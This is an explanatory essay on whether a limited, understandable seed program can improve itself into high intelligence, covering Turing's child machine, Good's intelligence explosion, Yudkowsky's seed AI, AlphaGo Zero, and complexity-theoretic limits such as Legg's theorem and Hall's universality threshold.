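# Self-improving intelligence from a limited, understandable starting point

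## The question and where it comes from

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that raises its own performance, whether by learning from its mistakes or by rewriting its own code. Researchers have discussed the idea since the early years of the electronic computer. One old question is whether a program that does badly at almost everything could, given enough time, become more capable than the people who wrote it. The program might misread instructions, lose at most games and write clumsy code, but it can change itself and keep the changes that help. People sometimes phrase this as whether one can build an idiot that becomes a genius. The question has practical appeal because nobody knows how to write a genius by hand, but a team of programmers might be able to write the idiot, and might even understand how it works.

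Something like this has already happened in the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned without any records of human games by playing itself millions of times. According to Scientific American, it needed only days to surpass the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. But its skill was limited to Go, and it did not change the learning procedure its programmers had given it.

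Some AI agents now edit their own code, test the variants and keep those that perform better. According to *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026), progress usually slows or stalls once such an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure.

Writers on the subject use its terms loosely, so a few definitions are useful. A *seed* is the first version of a system whose builders intend it to improve itself. *Self-improvement* is any process by which a system raises its own later performance, including ordinary learning. *Recursive self-improvement* is the narrower case in which the gains also make the system better at finding further gains, as when a coding agent rewrites its own editing tools and so edits better the next time. *Takeoff* is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A seed may start well below human ability, in which case it must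 improve a great deal before takeoff can begin.

### Turing's child machine

The proposal to start with a limited system and work up from there goes back at least to the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950) described an "imitation game", in which a machine tries to pass for a human being in typed conversation, and asked how anyone would program a machine to play it well. He wrote that he would be surprised if the job took more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of storage. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish, if none of their work was discarded. Working 365 days a year, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, roughly the storage he had allowed for.

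Turing thought a quicker method was desirable. He observed that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience, and he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If there is so little mechanism, programmers could easily write something like it, and educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child. Raising a child takes some fraction of an adult's time for twenty years, which the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, estimates is less than 1% of the effort of writing the adult mind directly. Hall also supports starting with the child's mind because adults go on learning. Anyone who writes an adult mind therefore has to write the ability to learn anyway, and might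 as well write that first and leave the rest to the machine.

Turing did not expect to find a good child program at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, then try another. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. It should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will cure it. Rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. If the pupil receives nothing else, the amount of information it gets cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so learning something like a poem would be slow. Turing therefore also wanted the teacher to give instructions in a symbolic language. He had taught a few things to one simple child machine, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment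 to count as a real success.

Turing's scheme includes two kinds of improvement. The machine improves its performance through education, but the experimenter, not the machine, replaces its design with a better one. The scheme also leaves a little room for something more recursive. In a machine with built-in logic, some rules would govern which step of reasoning to try next, and these rules make the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner" even when both reason soundly. The teacher could supply some of these rules, but the machine might also arrive at others by generalizing from its own experience. It would then be learning how to think better, and would presumably learn the next rule more easily.

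The weak point of the notebook comparison is its assumption that a child's brain contains little mechanism. Turing himself called this a hope, and he left open whether the best child machine would be as simple as possible or would have a complete system of logical inference built in. Hall considers the estimate of the child's complexity quite optimistic. The 1950 paper also doesn't argue that the pupil would surpass its teachers. Turing made that claim a year later, when he wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

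Self-improvement has been a topic in AI research from the beginning. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field took shape, listed it among seven aspects of the problem and stated that a truly intelligent machine would probably engage in it. According to Hall, the learning systems that followed improved for a while, then stopped improving at a disappointingly low level. Many researchers concluded that the idea of a machine improving itself without bound was mistaken, and called it the "bootstrap fallacy".

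### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for runaway self-improvement comes from the statistician I. J. Good. He had already sketched it in the report Good (1959), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where a machine that is "good enough" goes to work on designing a better one. The version that later writers quote is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs, with one step added that Good left unstated, as follows:

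1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. A machine that far surpasses human beings at designing machines can design a machine better than itself (the unstated step).

The conclusion is that once an ultraintelligent machine exists, it can design a better one, which can design a still better one. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

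Good needed the added step because his definition guarantees only a machine that designs machines better than people do, not one that can improve on itself. Such a machine may be able to do so, because by assumption people have just built a machine more intelligent than they are, and a better designer ought to be able to do the same. Good himself had few doubts. In lines that the writer Vernor Vinge reproduces in *Technological Singularity*, he thought it more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention they need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

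The word "explosion" adds a claim about speed, which the philosopher David Thorstad disputes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. Even a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Research also tends to get harder as it goes on, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Thorstad's main example is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chip capacity kept doubling steadily only because companies put vastly more labor and money into the research.

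This is good evidence that improvements can become harder to find. Its implications for Good's machines are less clear, because the chips of 1971 did not make the engineers of 2014 more intelligent, whereas recursion would improve the researcher. Harder problems would slow progress, while better researchers would speed it up. Good gave no reason to think that the second effect must be larger, and neither of his premises establishes how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

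A weak start poses a more basic difficulty. Good's machine already surpasses every human being when the process begins, but a seed is worse than its own programmers at designing machines, so nothing in Good's premises suggests that it could improve on their work. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described this problem in a 1966 passage that Scientific American has reprinted. He thought a program with a model of its own workings could apply its problem-solving power to itself, but the programs of the day were "not quite smart enough" for this and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

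Good had considered the stages below human intelligence a few years earlier. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form, so most of the difficulty must lie far below the human level. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he suggested that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard". People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. His guess for the date was 1978.

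The lizard does not redesign itself as a seed would, though it looks like one. People build both the lizard and the baby, and the machine takes over the designing only after it has grown up into something like Newton. Turing's account is similar, since the experimenter does the redesigning and the child does the learning. Neither account describes a weak machine that redesigns itself until it reaches human ability.

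### Yudkowsky's seed AI

That idea got its name from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI then early in his career. The term "seed AI" appears in the announcement of Yudkowsky (1998), *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a long work in progress also titled "The Art of Seed AIs". A year later, in a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: AI*, he claimed to have coined the term and defined it. A seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or can create new infrastructure through nanotechnology.

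*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fullest early account. It begins by contrasting human design with evolution. Evolution has no foresight, so it had to assemble many specialized abilities, each useful for some other reason, before general intelligence could appear on top of them. Because human designers can plan ahead, they can put together all the parts of a general intelligence at once, each in a crude form. These parts may then work together as "a complete but imbecilic mind" that serves as a framework for further development. Once the whole has any intelligence, that intelligence can be used to build the rest.

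Yudkowsky warned that a primitive, or "imbecilic", mind need not be architecturally simple and might require a tremendous amount of functional complexity. Similarly, the first airplanes flew badly but already had wings, an engine and controls. He blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for a single principle from which intelligence would follow. Turing's notebook and Yudkowsky's imbecile are therefore very different to build, although both perform poorly at first.

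Yudkowsky also expected much less from the early stages than the name "seed" suggests. The weaker an AI is, the smaller the parts of itself that it can understand. At first it would have to work on small components, using clear performance measures supplied by the programmers, who would do nearly all of the improving themselves. He denied that one could start with an unintelligent core and wait for it to become intelligent. Recursive self-improvement was "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and most of the paper describes the general intelligence that has to come first. In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), he wrote that the remaining work would look more like teaching than programming only at a late stage, whereas Turing had hoped to begin with teaching.

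The popular version leaves out most of these conditions. The reference page on LessWrong, an online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, says a seed AI would probably start with minimal intelligence and rewrite its own code, without human intervention, until it reached or passed human ability. This is closer to the idiot who becomes a genius than anything in the 2002 paper. The paper is entirely theoretical. Yudkowsky had no working seed AI, and he did not say how unintelligent a complete mind could be and still improve itself.

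### Three questions in one

Turing, Good and Yudkowsky were partly answering different questions, and much of the later disagreement comes from running them together.

One question is whether a program that starts with little ability can become highly capable. Self-improvement may die out unless the program starts above some level of ability. Hall uses "universality" to mean a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and he leaves open whether the average human has it.

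Good, Turing and Yudkowsky also differ on who must understand the system. Good held that people would need to know more about the brain, or about human thought, before they could design the first ultraintelligent machine, and he would not guess at the principles of later ones. Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it, especially in the later part of its education, and he did not think this would prevent teaching. Yudkowsky thought the machine itself needed the understanding, because a seed AI that cannot understand its own code has no good way to choose what to change. A program could therefore be clear to its programmers without being able to understand itself, or the reverse.

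The remaining question is whether a weak system that will improve greatly is already intelligent. Suppose two programs fail all the same tests today, but in ten years one will still be failing them and the other will outperform everyone. They have the same *level of performance*, meaning how well they do their tasks now, but they differ in their *capacity to improve*, meaning how much and how fast they can raise that level. Definitions of intelligence differ on whether the capacity to improve counts. Good's definition is based on what a machine can do, so by that standard both programs are equally stupid. If the capacity to improve counts as intelligence, the program that improves was never an idiot, and the claim that an idiot can become a genius is false by definition.

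## Four ways in which a starting point can be limited

People call the starting point of a self-improving system "limited" for at least four reasons. Its program may be short, it may perform badly, or it may contain little knowledge of its task and the world. People may also call it limited only because they can understand how it works. Turing's notebook was limited in length and knowledge, and Yudkowsky's imbecilic mind was limited in performance. An argument about one of these properties often fails for the others, and the best-known mathematical objection to self-improvement concerns only length.

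### AlphaGo Zero: little knowledge, high final ability

AlphaGo Zero began with almost no knowledge of Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what they gave it. The program had the rules, including the legal moves and a way of scoring finished games. It received the board as a 19 × 19 grid, and its training used the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. Its neural network started with random weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network), so its first moves were random.

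The program's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose alone. After the game, training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual result. The improved network makes later searches stronger, and those searches provide better targets for the next round of training.

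The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. After 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger network for about 40 days, on 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master had learned from human games before playing itself, and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

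More initial knowledge would not necessarily have helped. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours. The self-taught program also learned "ladders" only late in its training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

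AlphaGo Zero was limited in its knowledge of Go, and at first in its ability, but it benefited from much knowledge about how to build learning programs. Its designers took the network's architecture from work on image recognition and tuned the search settings in a preliminary run. It also needed roughly five million games of practice, which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls "vastly more" than Lee Sedol had played to become a champion (Axios, *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans*, 2017).

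### Short programs that people do not understand

The human genome gives a useful estimate of how large the starting point of a human mind is. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome takes at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Much of it is repetitive and could be compressed, and much of the rest has nothing to do with the brain. Even uncompressed, it is only about six times Turing's allowance of 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits.

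The estimate covers only the inherited instructions. A genome does nothing without a living cell to read it, and a newborn needs years of care and teaching before it can do much. But the genome shows that the instructions for a system able to learn physics can fit on a small memory card, and that a short program can be hard to write or understand. Evolution took billions of years to produce the genome. People can now read all of it but, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy observes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), still do not understand how it produces their intelligence.

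The code that trains a language model, a neural network that predicts text, is much smaller than the weights that result. The code may run to a few thousand lines, well under a megabyte, and its programmers can explain what each line does. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. The programmers wrote none of those weights, and reading the training code is not enough to understand them. The untrained model is therefore short, incapable, ignorant and fairly well understood, and training changes all four properties together, which may be why people so easily treat them as one.

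AIXI separates them again. AIXI is an ideal agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and its definition fits on one line, although Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, warns readers not to expect to grasp its full meaning from that line. The agent acts, makes observations and receives rewards, in an environment it knows nothing about. To choose its next action, it would proceed as follows:

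1. Consider every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, and discard those that do not fit what it has seen so far.
2. Give each remaining program a weight of 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another thus counts for about a thousandth as much.
3. Work out the total reward it can expect from each possible course of action, averaged over all these programs by weight.
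4. Take the first action of the best course, observe what happens, and begin again.

AIXI starts with no particular knowledge. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, it has no adjustable parameters and assumes only that some computable process generates its environment. In Hutter's theory, it is the most intelligent agent possible, by a formal measure of performance across all such environments. AIXI has a short definition, but no program can implement it because no computer can carry out its first step. Some programs run forever without producing the next observation, and no general method can identify them all.

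Researchers have built computable approximations of the ideal. Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. These results are modest compared with the ideal, largely because the approximations have limited computation.

General ability also differs from knowledge of one particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with much built-in knowledge of Earth would do better on Earth than AIXI. For example, Google's self-driving software would drive more safely than AIXI on AIXI's first attempt, but would do worse at anything unrelated to driving. A short definition can also need a long explanation. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) estimates that it takes "a whole book and more" to explain why AIXI is likely to be the most intelligent general-purpose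 agent.

### How much a closed program can add to itself

If a seed is short, a simple argument seems to show that it can never become much more complex. The argument uses *description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has a small description length, because a short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a description length close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that would let a shorter program produce it. The choice of programming language changes these values only by a constant.

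Suppose that a deterministic program runs for *t* steps without any input. It may rewrite itself as often as it likes. Anyone who wants to reproduce its final state needs only the original program, the number *t*, and a fixed instruction to run the program for that many steps and print the result. These ingredients together are a description of the final state, so its description length cannot be greater than theirs:

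K(state after *t* steps) ≤ K(program) + K(*t*) + *c*

K is description length, and *c* is the length of the fixed instruction, which does not depend on *t*. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) states the same bound for computable systems in general and lists the starting state separately from the rule that changes it.

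The bound is tight because even large numbers can be written in few bits. Writing *t* in binary takes about log<sub>2</sub> *t* bits, plus a few more to mark where the number ends. A standard code needs at most log<sub>2</sub> *t* + 2 log<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *t* + 1 bits. For 10<sup>18</sup> steps, which would take a machine about 32 years at a billion steps per second, this comes to 59.8 + 11.8 + 1, or about 73 bits. The program's state after those steps can therefore be described in at most about 73 bits more than the program itself, plus the constant. Those 73 bits are about as much information as nine typed characters, and doubling the running time adds roughly one more bit.

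The same reasoning works when counting versions instead of steps. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that the description length of the *n*th version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*. By the code above, the millionth version could add only about 30 bits plus a constant. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

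### Why description length is not ability

Yampolskiy's conclusion does not follow from the proof, because description length measures neither knowledge nor ability. A file of coin tosses has an enormous description length and is useless. A programmer could write a perfect Go player in a page or two of code that examines every possible continuation of the game to the end. This program would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to choose its first move, but it would have a smaller description length than many mediocre Go programs.

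The perfect player is useless because it's slow, and description length doesn't measure speed. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) explains that the shortest program for an object may take a very long time to produce it, while longer programs produce it quickly. A self-improving system could therefore become vastly more capable with little change in its description length, by finding faster ways to do what it could already do in principle.

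AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by self-play. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules of chess and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe. The trained weights take up megabytes and contain knowledge of openings, tactics and strategy, yet the description-length bound implies that nearly all of this was already present in the short program. Finzi and colleagues argue that the standard theory gives this odd result because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, for whom having the algorithm is much the same as having the result of running it for thousands of hours.

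They propose a different measure, *epiplexity*. It is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from some data, leaving out whatever looks random to that observer. They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off and change according to a fixed rule about their neighbors. Only 256 such rules exist, so eight bits specify any of them. They ran three of these rules for 48 rounds on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

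Rules 15, 30 and 54 are programs of the same length, and the researchers ran them for the same time, but their output differed in structure. The models learned rule 15 quickly, since it produces simple repeating patterns that leave little to learn. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was apparently random. On rule 54, they kept improving as the researchers gave them more computation, and the measured epiplexity was high, which indicates a lot of learnable structure.

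This result is good evidence that a short program can generate something worth learning. It is weaker support for self-improvement, since none of the automata was set up to improve at anything, and Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not measure how useful the structure is for a particular task. The experiment also indicates that computation alone does not guarantee learnable structure, since a program that behaved like rule 30 could run for a long time and produce little of it.

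Yampolskiy also makes an argument that does not mention description length but has a similar weakness. Suppose that a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself into a program that can. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the original program was able to solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. But the contradiction arises only because "able" changes its meaning. A child who cannot do algebra today may be able to do it after five years of school, but that does not mean the child can already do algebra.

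### What input changes

The bound also applies only to closed, deterministic programs. If a program reads data while it runs, the description of its final state must include that data, so the bound rises by the data's description length. A gigabyte of incompressible data raises it by eight billion bits, while 10<sup>18</sup> steps of computation raise it by 73 bits. A language model reads far more than a gigabyte in training, so the bound for a closed program places no serious limit on its weights.

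Randomness also raises the limit. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (Adriaans, 2019) compares a machine that only counts with one that tosses coins. To reach a state with a description length of *c* bits, the counting machine needs at least 2<sup>*c*</sup> steps, while the coin-tossing machine can get there in about *c* steps. A program could therefore add 73 bits with 73 coin tosses instead of 10<sup>18</sup> steps of calculation. But these bits contain no knowledge, so they help only if something selects the changes that work and discards the rest, as natural selection does with mutations.

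Contact with the world can keep supplying new information indefinitely. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) contrasts a closed self-rewriting program, which only draws consequences from its original axioms, with a system that keeps taking in content it could not have computed from its own history. If such content arrives regularly enough, the total description length of the system's history grows at least in proportion to the number of extensions, so it eventually exceeds any logarithmic limit. The mathematics is sound given that assumption, but the conclusion depends mostly on it. Description length can also grow without the system becoming more able. A camera pointed at falling rain, for example, would record content that nobody could have computed in advance.

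### Legg's theorem

A theorem by the computer scientist Shane Legg appears to be a more serious obstacle, because it concerns learners that do receive data. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next symbol. Such a predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg shows that, even with unlimited data, memory and time, a predictor that can learn every sequence whose description length is at most *n* bits must itself have a complexity of about *n* bits, apart from a constant.

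The proof constructs a sequence that defeats a given predictor:

1. Ask the predictor for its first guess, before it has seen anything, and make the first symbol the opposite.
2. Show it that symbol, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite. Continue in this way forever.
3. The predictor is wrong about every symbol of the resulting sequence, so it never learns it.
4. A program that generates the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses. The sequence is therefore hardly more complex than the predictor.

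So a predictor with a description length of 1,000 bits must fail on some sequence of about 1,000 bits. A predictor that could learn every sequence up to a million bits would need a description length of about a million bits. Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits can learn every sequence up to *n* bits, so this lower bound can't be raised by much. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the opponent can choose whichever symbol the predictor considers less likely.

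This proof also applies to a seed that rewrites itself as it reads, because each of its guesses still depends only on its original program and the symbols it has read. It therefore counts as a single predictor of the same length as its original program. So a short seed that learns only from the sequence it is predicting cannot learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, even with unlimited time.

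But a seed may not need to learn every sequence. Short predictors can learn many sequences that are far more complex than they are. A program that always guesses zero will learn any sequence that consists of a long random string followed by zeros forever. Legg also describes one small, fixed predictor that learns every sequence whose *n*th symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to compute. After reading *n* symbols, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> steps, keeps those whose output matches what it has read, and uses the first of them in a fixed order to predict the next symbol. Eventually it settles on a program that generates the sequence.

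So any program that generates a sequence only a complex predictor can learn must, again and again, take at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps to reach the *n*th symbol. When *n* is 100, this is more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps, about a trillion times as many as in the earlier example. If the regularities that matter on Earth take fewer steps to compute, as seems likely, Legg's theorem does not rule out a short seed learning them.

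The small predictor does not show that a *practical* short seed exists, though, because it might need some 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps to guess the symbol after the hundredth. Legg notes that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that take computing time into account. Every practical seed, which must be both fast and short, will therefore fail on some sequence that is itself fast and simple to generate. These failures may matter little in nature, where nothing constructs sequences to defeat a particular program, but they could matter a great deal against an opponent with a copy of the seed's code.

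A seed can also produce a more complex predictor by taking in information from elsewhere. Suppose it first reads a library of a billion incompressible bits, unrelated to the symbols it will later predict. The resulting predictor may have a description length of about a billion bits, and the theorem no longer rules out that it can learn every sequence up to roughly that complexity. So the theorem requires a very general predictor to be complex, but it does not require the seed to be. Most libraries of that size, however, would not contain the information needed to learn all those sequences.

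Legg also concludes that, in any given formal system of mathematics, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity once that complexity passes a certain level. He estimates this level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems, or about 125 characters of text. Powerful predictors do exist above it, but people would have to look for them mainly by experiment. The limit applies to proving one very strong property, and programmers may still understand quite well how a longer program works.

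### What has to come from outside

A short seed that contains little knowledge can therefore become capable only if it gets a lot from elsewhere. A language model gets most of this as data, from text that people have already written. Data are of little use without some initial assumptions about which patterns to expect, but those assumptions may take up much less space than the data. AlphaGo Zero didn't need a collection of existing games because it could produce its own.

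AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it a complete environment in a few rules. The rules of Go determine exactly what follows from every move, so the program could play millions of games without any contact with the world. Medicine has no such rules, so a program can learn what a new drug does to a patient only by running an experiment, consulting the results of earlier ones, or relying on a simulation that people have built and that may be wrong. An experiment with patients can take years, while AlphaGo Zero finished a game about every twentieth of a second.

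Computation turns simple rules into usable skill. AlphaGo Zero needed only one machine with four of Google's specialized chips to play a match, but its training used 64 graphics processors and 19 other processors just to adjust the network, not counting the hardware that played the training games. If nobody can supply the computation it needs, a short program may be no more practical than the perfect Go player. Programmers also can't easily find a good seed by trying every short program. Yampolskiy suggests that such a search might work if the smallest workable seed is very small, but there are more than 10<sup>30</sup> possible strings of just 100 bits.

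The seed also needs an *evaluator*, the test or score that determines whether a change counts as an improvement. AlphaGo Zero had two. The rules determined who won each game, and each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, replacing it only if it won more than 55% of them. Anyone could recompute both results from the rules and the moves, so they add nothing to the description length. The result of a laboratory experiment does add to it, because the program could not have calculated that result.

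Good evaluators are easy to write for Go but hard to write for general intelligence. In Go, a weak player can check who won a game between two much stronger ones by counting the points. Yampolskiy asks how a system should compare two versions of itself when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each game and every other task the system might face. A system trying to become more intelligent would also have to test for abilities beyond its own, which Yampolskiy regards as an unsolved problem.

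## Is there a least ability that self-improvement needs?

A seed may have plenty of data, enough computing power and a good evaluator, but still be too weak to use them. It might find a few easy improvements to itself and then no more. Self-improvement may therefore have a *threshold*, a level of ability below which it stops and above which it sustains itself. If so, a seed that starts below the threshold can't become highly intelligent unless someone else first improves it to that level.

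### Von Neumann's critical size

The mathematician John von Neumann proposed such a threshold for machines that build other machines. His lectures on the subject, from the late 1940s, appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, as a lathe does when it cuts screws. But living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and over many generations some lines have become far more complex than their ancestors. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, while those above it can build automata as complex as themselves or more so.

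He also worked out how an automaton above the critical size could reproduce:

1. One part, the constructor, builds any machine whose plan it receives.
2. Another part, the copier, duplicates plans.
3. A controller makes the constructor build the machine in the plan, makes the copier duplicate the plan, and puts the duplicate inside the new machine.
4. The automaton carries a plan of these three parts, so the machine it builds is a complete copy of itself, plan included.

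If someone adds an extra arm to the plan, the automaton will build a machine with an arm that the automaton lacks. The new machine inherits the plan, so all its descendants will have the arm too.

But the automaton did not design the arm, which had to come from a person or a lucky copying error. Von Neumann's critical size is a threshold for building, and software easily meets it, since almost any computer can copy a program or run an altered one. A seed also has to design its own changes, so if it is too weak to improve itself, the reason must be that it cannot find changes worth making.

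### Hall's arguments about universality

Hall asks whether learning has a threshold of its own. Universality, his term for the ability to improve without limit, is a stronger property than human-level intelligence. If people built an AI as intelligent as they are, it could build another of the same level, and so on, without any of them being better than the first.

Universality is also different from speed. Hall calculates that if computers keep improving at their past rate, hardware of the same cost will run a human-level AI 1,000 times as fast ten years after its invention. The AI could then take a college course in ten minutes, but it would still be unable to learn any subject that it could never have learned at its original speed.

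He first gives the case against universality, beginning with animals. Crows, dolphins and chimpanzees all learn, but each species seems to have a limit on the concepts it can form. Chimpanzees will never build a chimpanzee-level AI. People learn far more, but much of their learning, such as that of a first language, goes through fixed phases and then ends. Nobody's self-improvement has ever led to runaway growth in intelligence. This is good evidence about brains but weaker evidence about programs, because no animal can read or rewrite its own brain.

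The history of AI gives a more direct reason for doubt. In 1958 the AI pioneer John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would learn from what people told it. It inspired useful work on logic and planning, but never learned in the general way he wanted. According to Hall, later programs could learn from experience only within an area that programmers had marked out, and programs with a wider scope gained new knowledge only when somebody programmed it in. Even AM and Eurisko, the two discovery programs that came closest to what researchers wanted, eventually stopped making progress.

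These failures are the evidence behind the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepts that every self-improving program by then had stalled, but points out that this may not be true of all possible programs. His division fits less well today because language models learn about a very wide range of subjects from data, although people still design and run their training.

The last argument against universality concerns *inductive bias*, the assumptions that make a learner prefer some patterns to others before it has seen any data. A strong bias makes learning fast when the assumptions are right, but the learner may never discover anything they exclude. Weakening the bias excludes less but makes learning too slow to be practical on problems of realistic size. So it seems that any usable learner must have limited generality, though, as with Legg's theorem, this matters less if a seed only needs to learn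 about the world it is in and how to improve programs.

On the other side, Hall begins with Solomonoff induction, AIXI's method of prediction, which can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out, but he sees no barrier to better and better approximations, and therefore no fixed level at which all learners must stop. He is probably right that no theorem sets such a level. Even so, a weak seed may be unable to find the better approximations, or may lack the computing resources to run them.

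An engineer who had seen only factories might have declared self-reproduction impossible, because no factory had ever reproduced itself, yet cells do it all the time. Hall suggests that a mind might contain something like von Neumann's constructor, but for concepts, and might grow as a young reptile does. The young animal takes smaller bites than the adult but could eat all the same food given enough time. The analogy with self-reproduction is a good reason not to treat repeated failure as proof of impossibility, but it is not evidence that concepts can grow in this way.

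Hall's argument from evolution has more substance. Evolution searches for useful changes and builds on the ones it finds, but each addition increases the number of possible further changes. By the logic of the bootstrap fallacy, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It did not, so the way genes represent bodies must somehow keep useful changes easy enough to find. If researchers knew how, they might do the same for software.

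Evolution is the best argument that a seed could start with very little ability, because evolution has no intelligence and requires only variation, inheritance and selection. But it had billions of years and an enormous number of organisms. A weak improver may achieve a great deal if it can tolerate a huge number of failures, though most programs cannot.

Hall also mentions that people feel no set limit to what they could learn, and that humans have achieved far more than other apes, but he finds the scientific community the most compelling case. A single scientist has a limited memory, grows old and dies, and may cling to a mistaken theory for an entire career. The community lacks these limits, or has them to a much smaller degree. When its members have different biases, one of them may find the assumptions that suit a new problem. Scientists have also learned things that are very foreign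 to human instinct, such as that the solid ground is a planet moving through space. Hall reasons that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build many and have them work as a scientific community does, which would make universality possible.

The claim that science has no upper bound is the weak step in this argument. Science has grown for a few centuries with ever more people and money, so we cannot tell from its record what a community of fixed size could do indefinitely. But the argument does show that a group can be well above a threshold that none of its members could cross alone.

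### The Catch-22

Hall concludes that self-improvement could build on itself without limit only once there was a community of AIs at the level of research scientists. He suspects that the average person is just below universality. He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. These figures are rough, since only about 0.4% of people score above 140 on the usual scale, and Hall notes that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate.

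His conclusion seems to create a Catch-22 for the seed. A program cannot improve itself without limit until it is as good as a community of researchers, but people wanted a self-improving program because they didn't know how to build anything that good.

This is a serious problem for the popular picture of a weak program that rewrites itself, alone, until it surpasses its makers. It is less serious for other ways of starting small. Turing and Yudkowsky both relied on people in the early stages, and AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by ordinary learning. A program could therefore reach Hall's threshold through learning and human help, and only then start improving its own design. Hall's threshold is also for *unlimited* improvement. A weaker program might still improve itself by a limited amount, and the question is how capable that would make it.

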